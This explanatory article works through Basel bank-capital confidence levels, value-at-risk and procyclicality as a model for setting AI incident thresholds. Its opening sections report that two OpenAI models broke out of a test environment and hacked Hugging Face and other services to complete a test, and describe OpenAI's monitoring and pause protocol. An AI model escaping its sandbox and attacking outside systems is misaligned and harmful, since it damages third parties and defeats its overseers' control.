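# Choosing a confidence level: bank tail-risk capital as a model for AI incident thresholds

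## Confidence levels, bank capital and AI incident triggers: the basic ideas

A company that trains or runs advanced AI systems will sometimes find that one of them has done something it should not have. Most such events are minor, and a company that halted work over every one would get little done, but a few could be early signs of serious harm. The company or its supervising authority therefore has to decide how extreme the evidence must be before work stops, and whether that threshold should stay fixed as the systems and the conditions around them change.

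Bank regulators have long dealt with a similar question. They choose a probability, usually 99.9 percent over one year, and require a bank to hold enough capital (its shareholders' money) to cover loan losses with that probability, rather than every conceivable loss. Economists have since argued about whether the probability should vary with the business cycle, and about what to do when there is too little data to estimate such rare losses.

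The question became practical for AI in July 2026, when two OpenAI models broke out of a controlled test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, along with four unnamed services, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). ABC News' *OpenAI pauses some AI training after autonomous cyberattack* (2026) reports that the models targeted Hugging Face as a possible source of material for completing an internal test. OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks. Its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, a method that trains a model by rewarding its successes, was still on hold on 18 August.

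### A thousand versions of next year

Suppose a bank has lent €10 billion to many companies. In an average year, 1 percent of the borrowers default, and the bank loses 45 percent of what each defaulting borrower owes. Its average yearly loss, called the **expected loss**, is then 1% × 45% × €10 billion, or €45 million. The Basel Committee, which writes the capital standards that national bank regulators put into force, computes expected loss the same way in *An Explanatory Note on the Basel II IRB Risk Weight Functions* (2005). Banks treat expected loss as a cost of doing business and cover it through the interest they charge and the provisions they set aside.

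Actual losses scatter widely around the average, because a bad economy pushes many borrowers into default together. *A dimension reduction approach for loss valuation in credit risk modelling* (He, Khedher and Spreij, 2024) explains that analysts generally have to estimate this spread by simulation, in which a computer repeatedly draws possible outcomes at random. The example below ranks 1,000 simulated versions of the coming year from the smallest loss to the largest. The losses are invented, but they are close to what the Basel formula gives for corporate loans of this quality that fall due within a year.

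| Rank | Loss (€ million) | Simulated years with a larger loss |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 22 | 500 |
| 900 | 112 | 100 |
| 962 | 191 | 38 |
| 990 | 330 | 10 |
| 991 to 998 | 340, 350, 365, 380, 400, 425, 460, 510 | 9 down to 2 |
| 999 | 630 | 1 |
| 1,000 | 940 | 0 |

The whole list roughly shows the **loss distribution**, which gives the probability of every size of loss. A **quantile** is a cut-off in that distribution. In 990 of the 1,000 simulated years the loss is €330 million or less, so €330 million is the 99 percent quantile, or 99th percentile. The **confidence level** is the percentage, and **value-at-risk** (VaR) is the loss at that level, which is €330 million at 99 percent and €630 million at 99.9 percent.

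A confidence level means little without its **horizon**, the period over which losses accumulate. Here the horizon is one year. A bank that set a 99.9 percent limit on its one-day losses would expect to exceed it about once in 1,000 days, which is less than three years.

**Unexpected loss** is the part of a loss above the expected €45 million. The name is slightly misleading, because banks know such losses will come, but not when or how large they will be. **Credit capital** absorbs these losses. At a confidence level of 99.9 percent, the bank needs €585 million, which is its VaR of €630 million minus the expected loss. At 99 percent it would need €285 million, so adding less than one percentage point of confidence more than doubles the capital required. The current Basel rules, published by the BIS (the Bank for International Settlements), still make this distinction. Capital requirements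 cover unexpected loss, and separate parts of the rules deal with expected loss. The committee measures VaR from zero, but some economists measure it from the average loss, which would put this bank's VaR at €585 million.

VaR marks where the tail begins but doesn't measure how large the losses are beyond that point. **Expected shortfall** is the average of those losses. The ten worst years in the table average €480 million, which is the expected shortfall at 99 percent. If the loss in the worst year rose from €940 million to €2 billion, the 99.9 percent VaR would not change, but the 99 percent expected shortfall would rise to €586 million.

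At 99.9 percent, the expected shortfall of this list would be based on a single simulated year. For the capital that banks calculate for their own purposes, He and colleagues give 99.95 percent as the usual quantile. It would take 2,000 simulated years for even one to lie beyond that. A quantile with so few observations past it is a **tail quantile**. We can always simulate more years to get more observations, but we can't do that with historical data.

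### What 99.9 percent does and does not promise

The Basel Committee explains its 99.9 percent confidence level by saying that a bank's losses should exceed its capital "on average once in a thousand years". This frequency comes from a model, because nobody has observed a bank for a thousand years. The table above likewise contains a thousand versions of one year, all produced by the same model. The 99.9 percent holds only if the model is right, and only for the stated horizon and the risks that the model counts.

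The Basel model assumes that a bank has a very large number of small loans, and that their losses are linked only through one common factor, roughly the state of the economy, which follows a normal distribution (a bell curve). The Basel Committee set the confidence level high partly to allow for errors in banks' estimates and in the model. Jackson, Perraudin and Saporta (2002), in *Regulatory and 'economic' solvency standards for internationally active banks*, worked with another widely used model, JP Morgan's CreditMetrics, and cautioned that the limited evidence on its performance with new data suggested it might overstate confidence levels.

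The horizon matters because a bank has to survive more than one year. If it restores its capital to the minimum each year, and its losses are independent from year to year, a 99.9 percent chance of surviving one year means a 97 percent chance of surviving thirty.

The third condition concerns what the calculation includes. A credit model leaves out losses from fraud or failed computer systems, for example, although Jackson and colleagues note that bad loans cause most bank failures. The definition of capital matters much more. Basel II required only a quarter to a half of a bank's required capital to be of a kind that absorbs losses while the bank is still operating. The rest could include subordinated debt, which the bank must repay to avoid failing. Kiema and Jokivuolle (2013), in *99.9%*, kept the committee's model but counted only the capital that absorbs losses in an operating bank.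 They found that, for a bank with loans of average quality, this capital sufficed with a probability of 95 to 99 percent. At the lower end, it would fall short about one year in twenty.

If only half of the example bank's €585 million absorbs losses, the bank can withstand a loss of €337 million, including its provisions for expected loss, and ten of the simulated years are worse than that. If only a quarter does, it can withstand €191 million, and 38 years are worse, or about one in 26. The formula and the official confidence level are the same in both cases. Kiema and Jokivuolle also found that counting interest from healthy loans lowered the failure rate, but it stayed well above one in a thousand. The later Basel III rules require considerably more common equity, the most reliable kind of capital.

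### Triggers and their two errors

A capital requirement also serves as a trigger for regulators to act. Jackson and colleagues found that most large international banks held more capital than the rules required, but argued that the minimum was still useful as a trigger if a bank's loans and capital deteriorated. The AI rules discussed here are triggers of this kind.

An **incident trigger** is a rule, fixed in advance, that requires a certain action when a given AI event, or a given rate of such events, is observed. The action might be **escalation**, which means passing the incident to people with more authority, inside the company or at a regulator. It might also be a **pause**, which means stopping a deployment, a training run or some other activity until stated conditions are met.

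OpenAI now has a rule that contains all of these. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a monitoring system in which automated detectors watch models during training and testing and pass suspicious activity to more powerful automated investigators. A likely violation of a critical security boundary sets off a top-priority alert, which pages the safety, security and research teams. If they cannot show conclusively within 30 minutes that the alert is mistaken, they are supposed to pause the activity.

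Any trigger can go wrong in two ways. It can fire when the risk has not risen (a **false alarm**) or fail to fire when the risk has risen (a **miss**). Moving the trigger point usually makes one of these errors less frequent and the other more frequent.

The loan figures show how raising an alarm threshold reduces false alarms but misses more real changes. A supervisor might treat a large yearly loss as a sign that the bank's loans have become riskier. If the loans have not changed, an alarm set at €330 million goes off falsely in 10 years out of 1,000, and one set at €630 million in only one. If the borrowers' probability of default doubles to 2 percent, the Basel formula implies that losses pass €330 million in about 36 years out of 1,000 and €630 million in about four, so the lower alarm misses the doubling in about 964 years and the higher one in about 996. One year's total loss is a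 poor detector at either threshold, and the higher threshold detects less even though it sounds stricter.

Moving from 99 to 99.9 percent makes a bank safer because it holds more capital, but a developer that moves its alarm from the 99th to the 99.9th percentile of normal activity will stop less often and later. Anyone who applies the banking figure to AI could therefore mistake a looser threshold for a stricter one.

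### Incidents and capabilities

AI companies also stop work when a model reaches a **capability threshold**, which is defined by what the model can do, even if it has never done it and no incident has occurred. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each have a safety framework that calls for stronger security and tighter controls on deployment when a model reaches such a threshold, as *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) summarises. Regulators have used the amount of computation used in training as a stand-in for capability. The European Union's AI Act, for instance, presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations.

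In August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that Astra, a model then in development, had reached the "Critical" level for cybersecurity. A model reaches that level if, for example, it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended real-world systems without human help. OpenAI paused the internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements. Astra had played no part in the attack on Hugging Face, so the company was holding back work that month for two separate reasons, an event and a test result. Its *Frontier Governance Framework* also covers the two separately, with one section on risk tiers and another on identifying and responding to critical safety incidents.

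The distinction matters for any approach that borrows from banking, because incidents recur and a developer can count them, rank the counts and ask how unusual this month's is. A capability finding is closer to a single judgment about one model, based on tests and expert opinion, with no past years to compare it with. "Cannot rule out" is a standard of evidence, but OpenAI attached no percentage to it. Companies can also change what they promise to do at a threshold. Anthropic had committed to pausing the training of models whose capabilities exceeded its ability to control them, but it rolled back that commitment in February 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

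### The analogy

A capital requirement and an incident trigger both set how far into the tail of rare, severe outcomes to guard, and neither can cover all of it. A bank could in principle lose its entire loan book in one year, but the Basel Committee regards holding capital against that as economically inefficient. An AI developer could rule out incidents only by running no models. Both rules also impose a burden when nothing goes wrong. A bank cannot put the capital it holds in reserve into profitable investments. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring uses roughly 20 percent as much computing power as running the models it watches, not counting the research that a pause delays. Whoever sets either rule must weigh this steady, visible burden against a rare and much larger loss whose probability is hard to know.

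Published work has begun to apply mechanisms from bank regulation to AI, but it has not set a confidence level for an AI trigger. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (Mehta, 2026) matches six mechanisms from the Basel III rules, including capital buffers, with counterparts for AI developers, and works through the controls that a hypothetical model would face. None of the thresholds in that example is a quantile of a loss distribution. Mehta explicitly presents them all as illustrative and leaves their calibration to a future pilot.

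## How regulators arrived at 99.9 percent

Under the first Basel Accord, of 1988, a bank had to hold capital worth 8 percent of its loans to companies, however risky the companies were. According to Jackson and colleagues, regulators picked 8 percent because it was the lowest ratio they saw among banks with a reputation for good practice. They did not derive it from a probability. Basel II, issued in 2004, let a bank replace the flat charge with a formula if its supervisor approved. Under this **internal ratings-based approach**, the bank estimates the risk of each loan, and the formula converts the estimates into a capital requirement. The 99.9 percent is one number in the formula, and its meaning depends on the others.

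### From one borrower to a whole portfolio

The formula starts from a model of a single borrower that the economist Robert Merton published in 1974. A company defaults if its assets are worth less than it owes when its debt falls due. Oldrich Vasicek later extended the model to many borrowers at once. In Vasicek's version, two things move a company's assets over the year. One is the common factor, roughly the economy, and the other is the company's own luck. Each is a random draw from the standard normal distribution, the bell curve with an average of zero and a standard deviation of one. The model mixes them into a score:

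score = √R × common factor + √(1 − R) × own luck

R is the **asset correlation**. If R is 0, the economy has no effect and borrowers default independently. The closer R is to 1, the more they default together.

A borrower defaults when its score falls below a cut-off. The bank can find the cut-off without knowing the borrower's assets or debts, because the weights make the score follow the standard bell curve. If the bank estimates a default probability (PD) of 1 percent, the cut-off is −2.326, because 1 percent of the area under the curve lies to the left of that point.

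Now suppose we know the year's common factor, and call it y. Only the borrower's own luck is still uncertain, and its chance of default becomes

N[(G(PD) − √R × y) / √(1 − R)]

Here N(x) is the probability that a standard normal draw falls below x, and G, the inverse of N, converts a probability back into a value of x. In a bad year y is negative, which raises the chance of default.

For a given value of the factor, borrowers default independently of each other, so their individual luck averages out in a large portfolio. Suppose the year is bad enough to give every borrower a 14 percent chance of default. Among 100 equal borrowers, the share that defaults would typically differ from 14 percent by about 3.5 percentage points. Among 10,000, the difference would be only about 0.35 points. The Basel model assumes an infinitely large portfolio, so the loss depends only on the common factor.

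A bank's losses rise as the factor falls, so the loss it exceeds in one year out of 1,000 is the loss it suffers at the factor's one-in-1,000 value, −3.090. Zimper (2013) proves this formally in *The Minimal Confidence Levels of Basel Capital Regulation*. A regulator who chooses a confidence level for losses is therefore choosing how bad an economy the bank must survive.

Two steps remain. The formula multiplies the default rate in that bad year by the **loss given default** (LGD), the share of a defaulted loan that the bank fails to recover. It then subtracts the expected loss:

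capital = LGD × N[(G(PD) + √R × G(0.999)) / √(1 − R)] − LGD × PD

The minus sign in front of √R has become a plus because the bad draw is negative.

The Basel Committee chose this model because it wanted the capital for a loan to depend only on that loan, not because it thought the model the most accurate. Most banks and supervisors would have found it too complex to take the rest of the bank's portfolio into account. Michael Gordy, an economist at the US Federal Reserve, showed in 2003 that essentially only models with one common factor and very many small loans allow capital to be set loan by loan in this way. The committee said that it did not mean to express a preference for this model over others, and it encouraged banks to use whatever models suited them for managing their own risks.

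### The formula at work

The example bank has lent €10 billion, with a default probability of 1 percent and a loss given default of 45 percent. The only other input is the correlation. Default data from supervisors in the G10 countries suggested to the committee that riskier companies depend less on the economy and more on their own circumstances. It therefore set the correlation to slide from 0.24 for the safest companies to 0.12 for the riskiest:

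R = 0.24 × e^(−50 × PD) + 0.12 × (1 − e^(−50 × PD))

This leaves out a term too small to matter, and a reduction for companies with sales below €50 million. At a default probability of 1 percent, e^(−0.5) is 0.607, so R is 0.24 × 0.607 + 0.12 × 0.393, or 0.193. The capital at 99.9 percent then follows in five steps:

1. The square root of 0.193 is 0.439. Multiplying it by 3.090, the size of the bad draw, gives 1.357.
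2. Adding this to the cut-off of −2.326 gives −0.970.
3. Dividing by the square root of 1 − R, which is 0.898, gives −1.079.
4. The share of the bell curve below −1.079 is 14.0 percent. This is the default rate in the one-in-1,000 year, 14 times the average.
5. Multiplying by 45 percent gives a loss of 6.31 percent of the loans. Subtracting the expected loss of 0.45 percent leaves capital of 5.86 percent.

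Only the size of the bad draw changes at other confidence levels.

| Confidence level | Draw of the common factor | Borrowers defaulting | Loss (share of loans) | Capital (share of loans) | Capital on €10 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | −2.326 | 7.3% | 3.29% | 2.84% | €284 million |
| 99.5% | −2.576 | 9.2% | 4.13% | 3.68% | €368 million |
| 99.9% | −3.090 | 14.0% | 6.31% | 5.86% | €586 million |
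| 99.97% | −3.432 | 18.1% | 8.14% | 7.69% | €769 million |

The correlation matters as much as the confidence level. At 99.9 percent, the same loans would need capital of 3.6 percent if the correlation were 0.12 and 7.5 percent if it were 0.24. A regulator can reach almost any amount of capital at almost any confidence level by assuming a suitable correlation, and the correlation is harder to check than the confidence level. Carey (2002), in *A Guide to Choosing Absolute Bank Capital Requirements*, noted that the available data did not support confident estimates of how strongly borrowers depend on common factors.

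These figures apply to loans that fall due within a year. The full formula adds capital for longer loans, because the borrower's credit has more time to deteriorate. For a loan with a maturity of two and a half years, which the committee treats as standard, the requirement at 99.9 percent rises from 5.9 to 7.4 percent, close to the flat 8 percent set in 1988.

### Ways to choose the level

The model doesn't determine the confidence level, so regulators have to choose it. One method, which Federal Reserve economist Carey calls bottom-up, starts from the number of bank failures that policymakers are willing to accept. In Carey's example, policymakers accept that one bank in 100 may fail in a severe recession, defined as one with three times the usual number of defaults. For loans that default at an average of 1 percent a year, the recession rate is 3 percent, but about one bank in 100 will,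 by bad luck, see a rate of 5 percent or more. If banks lose half of each defaulted loan, capital of 2.5 percent lets the other 99 survive.

Carey's 99 percent differs from the 99 percent in the Basel formula, which determines how severe a downturn the formula assumes. Carey has policymakers choose the recession separately, so the percentage covers only the differences in luck between banks within it. This splits one obscure decision into two that a non-specialist can debate, but it gives no protection against a recession worse than the chosen one.

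Another method derives the confidence level from a credit rating. Rating agencies publish how often borrowers with each rating have defaulted, so a bank that wants to keep an A rating can hold enough capital to fail no more often than A-rated borrowers do. Jackson and colleagues report that most large international banks set their own internal targets this way. In Standard & Poor's data for 1981 to 1999, A-rated borrowers defaulted at an average rate of 0.04 percent a year, which implies a confidence level of 99.96 percent. In Moody's data, which go back to 1920 and include the Great Depression, the rate was 0.08 percent, which implies a level of 99.92 percent. The method uses default records to set the level, but someone still has to decide which years to include.

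Ideally, economists would weigh the cost of a bank failure against the cost of capital. Zimper says a full model of bank regulation would have to do this, but accepts 99.9 percent as the regulator's answer. For the example bank, suppose purely for illustration that each extra euro of capital costs society 2 cents a year in lost lending. Raising the confidence level from 99 to 99.9 percent takes another €302 million of capital, which costs €6 million a year and lowers the yearly probability of failure by 0.9 percentage points. This is worth doing if a failure costs more than about €670 million. Going on to 99.97 percent costs another €3.7 million a year but lowers the probability by only 0.07 points, so it is worth doing only if a failure costs more than €5.2 billion.

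Jackson and colleagues cite an average loss to the US deposit insurer of about 27 percent of a failed bank's assets between 1980 and 1994, which would be €2.7 billion here. With that estimate, the regulator should go to 99.9 percent but not to 99.97. Going to 99.97 would also be worthwhile if capital cost 1 cent per euro instead of 2, and the estimate leaves out any damage to the wider economy. The cost of capital and the cost of a failure are both hard to measure, which helps explain why regulators have looked for an easier approach.

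The easier method is top-down. Policymakers decide how much capital the banking system as a whole should hold, then adjust the formula, including its confidence level, until it produces that amount. Carey objects that the result is hard to relate to what policymakers ultimately care about, such as how many banks are likely to fail.

### The committee worked from the total

The Basel Committee mainly worked top-down. Jackson and colleagues report that it decided early on, in papers from 1999 and 2001, to keep the existing minimum level of capital in the system. A run of banking crises since 1988, including those in Japan and the rest of Asia, had probably made it reluctant to accept less capital. Carey also thought the committee had focused on top-down methods, mainly because few people could estimate or interpret the parameters that the alternative relied on.

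The Basel Committee's *Potential Modifications to the Committee's Proposals* (2001) shows how 99.9 percent came into the formula. That January, the committee had proposed a version with a confidence level of 99.5 percent, a fixed correlation of 0.20, and a scaling factor that multiplied the result. It then collected figures from banks on how the proposal would affect them. In November its working groups tested a new version meant to give banks "a modest capital incentive" to adopt the formula, meaning a somewhat lower requirement than the existing one. They dropped the scaling factor and raised the confidence level to 99.9 percent to make up for part of what the factor had covered. They also let the correlation fall as default probability rises.

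The figures below show the effect of each change on a three-year loan with a 1 percent default probability and a 50 percent loss given default. The first and last are the committee's own, and the middle two follow from its formula.

| Version of the formula | Capital (share of loan) |
|---|---|
| January: 99.5%, correlation 0.20, scaling factor | 10.0% |
| Without the scaling factor | 6.4% |
| Confidence level raised to 99.9% | 9.8% |
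| November: correlation lowered to 0.16 | 8.0% |

For this loan, the higher confidence level raised capital by almost exactly as much as the scaling factor had. The lower correlation then brought capital down to 8 percent, the same figure as in 1988. The stated probability of failure had dropped from one in 200 to one in 1,000, yet the bank would hold a fifth less capital against the loan. Only the safest loans required more capital than before. For a loan with a 5 percent default probability, the requirement fell from 26.5 to 14.8 percent.

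Carey's estimates suggest how much that fifth could matter. If banks held loans like the one in the table and had capital of 10 percent, Carey estimated that about one in 200 would fail in an episode like the American debt troubles of 1989 to 1991. With capital of 8 percent, nearly one in 20 would fail. The estimates assume that supervisors quickly force weakened banks to raise new capital, and that subordinated debt makes up a quarter of total capital.

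The final formula of 2004 kept 99.9 percent, with the somewhat higher correlations used in the worked example. In its explanatory note a year later, the committee acknowledged that the level "might seem rather high". It cited possible errors in the estimates and the model, and the fact that part of what counted as capital (Tier 2) absorbs losses less well than the core part (Tier 1). Both are reasons for a margin of safety, but neither explains choosing 99.9 percent over, say, 99.8. The Basel II text published by the BIS also temporarily tied the new requirements to the 1988 rules, setting a floor of 95 percent of the old amount in the first year, then 90 and 80 percent. Anyone who borrows 99.9 percent for an AI threshold is using a number that regulators adjusted until it gave a familiar amount of capital.

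### What the 1988 capital was worth

In a Bank of England study, Jackson and colleagues set out to measure how safe a bank was with the 1988 level of capital, which the committee may have been trying to preserve. They counted only the 4 percent that had to be shareholders' equity and reserves, and left out subordinated debt. They built three portfolios, each with 500 equal-sized corporate loans, that differed in credit quality. Two were based on a Federal Reserve survey and represented an average and a high-quality large American bank. The third matched the loan ratings that Deutsche Bank had published.

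Their simplified version of CreditMetrics moved borrowers at random between rating grades over one year, with a correlation of 0.20. On average, the bank recovered half of a defaulted loan. Downgrades also counted as losses because they make a loan worth less. The confidence level is the share of simulated years in which losses stayed within the 4 percent. The authors also varied their assumptions one at a time.

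| Assumptions | Average US bank | High-quality US bank | Deutsche Bank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 98.95% | 99.86% | 99.91% |
| A tenth of the loans make up 40% of the value | 98.75% | 99.82% | 99.90% |
| Only defaults count as losses | 99.34% | 99.95% | 99.96% |
| Bank recovers 70% of a defaulted loan | 99.79% | 99.99% | 99.99% |
| Losses add up over three years | 95.80% | 99.22% | 99.53% |

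In the baseline, the same rule implied a failure about every 95 years for one bank and about every 1,100 years for another. This variation is the main weakness of a flat requirement. Basel II instead fixed the confidence level and let the capital vary with the loans. The table also shows how much a confidence level depends on its assumptions. Jackson and colleagues preferred their baseline to the higher recovery rate partly because banks recover less in a downturn, when large losses occur.

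The upper end of Jackson and colleagues' range happens to match the 99.9 percent in the Basel formula, but the two figures use different definitions of capital. Theirs covers only equity and reserves, while the committee's covers all regulatory capital, including subordinated debt.

### Why banks chose a higher level

Large banks held themselves to a stricter standard than the 1988 rules required. To estimate that standard, Jackson and colleagues used the ratings that the agency FitchIBCA had given 251 banks at the end of 1998. Some of these ratings were high only because the agency expected a government or parent company to rescue the bank, so they estimated that effect statistically and removed it. The median rating fell from AA− to A, which corresponds to a confidence level of 99.96 percent by Standard & Poor's figures. They also used their credit model to estimate the confidence level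 implied by the core capital that each of 20 large American banks held. The median was 99.998 percent, although they suspected that the model was too optimistic.

Jackson and colleagues point to the swap market to explain why a bank would hold capital that no rule requires. In a swap, two parties exchange streams of payments, such as fixed interest for floating, and a bank will enter only a limited volume of swaps with a partner that might fail. Using Bank of England data on banks operating in London in 1998 and 1999 (48 of them by the end), they found that a rating one notch higher went with about £2.2 billion more in swap liabilities for a bank of the same size, compared with an average of £5.8 billion per bank. Banks rated below A− had very small swap volumes.

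The authors call this evidence suggestive, but rating and size together explained only about a fifth of the variation in swap volumes. Banks might also hold extra capital so that a bad year doesn't push them below the legal minimum. If that is their only reason, they will hold less capital when regulators lower the minimum, but if their trading partners insist on a strong rating, a lower minimum will change little.

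### Does the formula deliver 99.9 percent?

Zimper argues that a bank can follow the rules exactly and still fall short of the stated confidence level, even if the model is correct. The argument depends on the last step of the formula, which subtracts expected loss. The committee originally required capital for both expected and unexpected losses. It later required capital only for unexpected losses, and banks had to show that they made adequate provisions for expected losses.

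Zimper argues that those provisions cover the wrong losses. The model's expected loss is the average loss that today's healthy loans will cause over the coming year. Under the accounting rules of the time, a bank made provisions only after something had gone wrong with a loan. Zimper quotes the 2011 risk report of Standard Bank Group, a South African bank. The bank compared its expected losses with the write-downs it had already recognised, and deducted only a shortfall from capital. A bank that had just had a bad year would have large write-downs and no shortfall, so it would enter the next year with nothing set aside for newly bad loans.

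At worst, such a bank has only the capital the formula requires. The example bank would then have €586 million to cover all its losses, when it needs €631 million. It could survive a year in which 13.0 percent of its borrowers default, but not one with 14.0 percent. A factor draw of −2.996 or worse, which has a probability of 0.137 percent, would cause at least 13.0 percent to default. The bank would therefore fail about once in 730 years instead of once in 1,000. The gap is wider for riskier loans. Zimper calculates that the yearly probability of failure is about 0.9 percent when the loans have a default probability of 10 percent, and 4.4 percent when they have one of 20 percent.

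The committee's explanatory note, published eight years before Zimper's paper, contains a partial answer. Under the note, the stated confidence level holds only if "provisions or revenues" cover the expected loss. Zimper's worst case includes no revenues. The example bank would close the gap if it earned interest, after costs, equal to 0.45 percent of its loans, and lenders normally charge riskier borrowers more. Since 2018, the international accounting standard IFRS 9 has also required banks to provide for the losses they expect over the next twelve months, even on healthy loans. Banks may estimate those losses differently from the Basel formula, so the two amounts can still differ, but the timing problem Zimper described is now much smaller.

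For ordinary corporate loans, the objection was modest even in its original form. The definition of capital, which Kiema and Jokivuolle examined, undermines the 99.9 percent figure far more.

### What remains of the standard

The formula still uses 99.9 percent, and the BIS website still lists the Basel Committee's 2005 explanatory note as current. The current rules published by the BIS also still separate expected from unexpected losses. The confidence level stays the same in booms and recessions, which some economists have criticised.

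When the 2008 financial crisis convinced the committee that some loans needed more capital, it kept the confidence level at 99.9 percent and changed other parts of the calculation. The committee had concluded that large financial firms depended on each other more than its formula assumed. The Basel Committee's *IRB approach*, the chapter of the current rules that contains the formula, therefore multiplies the correlation by 1.25 for loans to regulated financial firms with at least $100 billion in assets, and to unregulated financial firms of any size. If the example bank had lent its €10 billion to such firms, the correlation would rise from 0.193 to 0.241 and the capital from 5.9 to 7.5 percent. Raising the confidence level to 99.97 percent instead would have required almost the same amount of capital.

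## Varying the confidence level with the economic cycle

The Basel formula uses 99.9 percent in both booms and recessions, but the capital it requires still rises and falls because banks revise their estimates of how many borrowers will default. A regulator who wants to reduce these swings can change the estimated loss distribution, for example by telling banks to average default rates over many years. The regulator can also vary the confidence level, or leave both alone and require an extra buffer that banks build up in good years and may run down in bad ones. Any of these methods can produce the same amount of capital, but they go wrong in different ways.

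### Fixed level, moving capital

Suppose a recession raises the default probability of the example bank's borrowers from 1 to 3 percent. The default cut-off moves from −2.326 to −1.881, and the correlation, which is lower for riskier companies, falls from 0.193 to 0.147. In the one-in-1,000 year, 22.5 percent of the borrowers default, up from 14.0 percent, and the bank loses 10.14 percent of its loans. Subtracting the expected loss of 1.35 percent leaves a capital requirement of 8.8 percent of loans. The requirement rises by half, from €586 million to €879 million, although the bank has made no new loans and the confidence level is the same. If the correlation had stayed at 0.193, the requirement would have been 11.2 percent.

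To hold the requirement at €586 million, the regulator would have to lower the confidence level to about 99.4 percent. Capital of 5.86 percent and provisions of 1.35 percent cover a loss of 7.21 percent, which the bank suffers when 16.0 percent of its borrowers default. That happens when the common factor falls to −2.51, and a draw at least that bad has a probability of 0.6 percent. According to the model, the bank's chance of failing within the year would therefore rise from one in 1,000 to about one in 170.

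Meanwhile, the recession reduces the capital the bank already has. Kashyap and Stein (2004), in *Cyclical implications of the Basel II capital standards*, give the example of a bank that has lent 100 and holds exactly the required 8. Loans worth 10 default and the bank loses 45 percent of their value, so its capital falls to 3.5. If the requirement on the remaining 90 stays at 8 percent, as under the 1988 rules, the bank needs 7.2 and is 3.7 short. If downgrades push the requirement to 10 percent, it needs 9 and is 5.5 short. A bank that cannot sell new shares in a recession has to lend less. Capital of 3.5 supports loans of about 44 at 8 percent, but only 35 at 10 percent.

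When many banks cut lending at once, companies that depend on them invest less, the recession deepens and more borrowers default. A rule that causes this is **procyclical**, meaning it reinforces the cycle.

### The case for a lower level in recessions

Regulators usually fix a probability of failure and then work out how much capital banks need to meet it. Kashyap and Stein object that this treats bank failures as the only thing that matters. In their model, the regulator also cares about worthwhile loans that banks turn down for lack of capital. An extra euro of capital makes more of these loans possible when capital is scarce, so the regulator should then accept a somewhat higher risk of failure. Otherwise the whole effect of the shortage falls on lending.

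They conclude that a regulator needs a family of risk curves, each showing how capital rises with a borrower's default probability at one confidence level. In their illustration, the regulator uses the 99.9 percent curve in good times and the 99.5 percent curve in a recession. At any given moment, a riskier borrower would still require more capital than a safer one, by the full amount set by the current curve, so banks would price risk properly. But if a recession turned a safe borrower into a risky one, the capital for that loan would rise less than it would under a single curve. For the example bank, moving to the 99.5 percent curve would cut the recession requirement from €879 million to €615 million, only 5 percent above its level before the recession.

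The argument depends on capital being scarcer in recessions, which it may not be, because losses reduce the supply of capital but there are also fewer good loans to make. Kashyap and Stein cite research by Joe Peek and Eric Rosengren on New England banks in the 1990–91 recession, which found that the banks that lost the most capital cut lending the most. Peek and Rosengren took care to show that weaker demand for loans did not explain the difference. Similarly, Skander van den Heuvel found that after interest rates rose, output fell further in American states whose banks had started with less capital.

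Kashyap and Stein disagree with people who argue that banks can simply draw on the surplus capital they usually hold. A bank chooses its surplus for the future it expects, they say, and a recession is almost by definition worse than expected. They compare the bank to a family with sensible savings, which still has to spend less when someone falls seriously ill.

A simple formula from another paper shows what else the argument takes for granted. Estrella (2001), in *The Cyclical Behavior of Optimal Bank Capital*, models a bank that weighs the cost of holding capital against the cost of failing. If the bank can adjust its capital freely, its best probability of failure is

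c / (c + f)

where c is the yearly cost of holding one euro of capital, and f is the cost of failure for each euro by which the bank's debts exceed its assets. A probability of 0.1 percent is right if f is 999 times c. If a recession doubles c and leaves f alone, the best probability rises to 0.2 percent, and the confidence level should fall to 99.8 percent. But if f doubles too, perhaps because a bank that fails in a crisis is more likely to bring others down, the level should stay at 99.9. Estrella did not apply the formula in this way, and it covers only the bank's own costs, but it identifies what the two sides would have to settle. The case for a lower level needs capital to become more expensive relative to failure, and the evidence from New England concerns only capital.

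### How much requirements would have moved

Kashyap and Stein estimated how much the Basel II formula would have raised capital requirements between the end of 1998 and the end of 2002, a period of slowdown in the United States and Europe. They took a fixed set of companies, estimated each one's default probability every year, and entered it into the formula. They did this using Standard & Poor's credit ratings for 3,599 companies, and separately using a model from the consulting firm KMV for 17,253. The KMV model builds on Merton's and responds quickly to share prices, while rating agencies try to keep the current state of the economy from affecting their ratings.

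| Borrowers in 1998 | Ratings: still healthy | Ratings: with defaults | KMV: still healthy | KMV: with defaults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | +31% | +86% | +14% | +36% |
| Investment-grade | +44% | +59% | +83% | +111% |
| Lower-rated | +43% | +96% | +3% | +22% |

The "still healthy" columns drop companies in the year after they default, so they mostly show the effect of downgrades, which the 1988 rules ignored. The other columns include defaulted companies and approximate the total strain on a bank's capital. Loans to the safest companies can deteriorate the most, and the capital requirement for them rose by 83 percent under the KMV model. Loans to lower-rated companies in the KMV sample already required capital of 15.6 percent in 1998, and those companies could hardly get riskier without defaulting.

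Earlier studies using credit ratings had mostly found increases of 15 to 20 percent. Kashyap and Stein suspected that those studies had left out companies that vanished from the data. In their own sample, 542 companies disappeared without a recorded default, and many had probably been doing badly. They assigned these companies the average later rating of similar companies. Leaving them out lowered the estimate for all borrowers from 31 to 20 percent. Kashyap and Stein concluded that Basel II might, "very loosely speaking", almost double the pressure that leads to a capital crunch. Their research began as a consulting project for Deutsche Bank, which would be subject to the new requirements.

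The choice of a fixed set of borrowers matters even more. Gordy and Howells (2004), in *Procyclicality in Basel II*, also simulated banks that replace maturing loans and become more selective in recessions, and found that requirements then moved less. The economist Charles Goodhart agreed that the assumption "matters a lot", but asked in *Discussant to M. Gordy and B. Howells* where banks would find better borrowers in a recession. Kashyap and Stein also held the loans fixed because a bank can keep its requirement steady by refusing credit to risky companies, and the steady requirement then doesn't show the harm already done. The fixed portfolio therefore measures pressure on lending better, though it overstates how much a bank's reported requirement would change.

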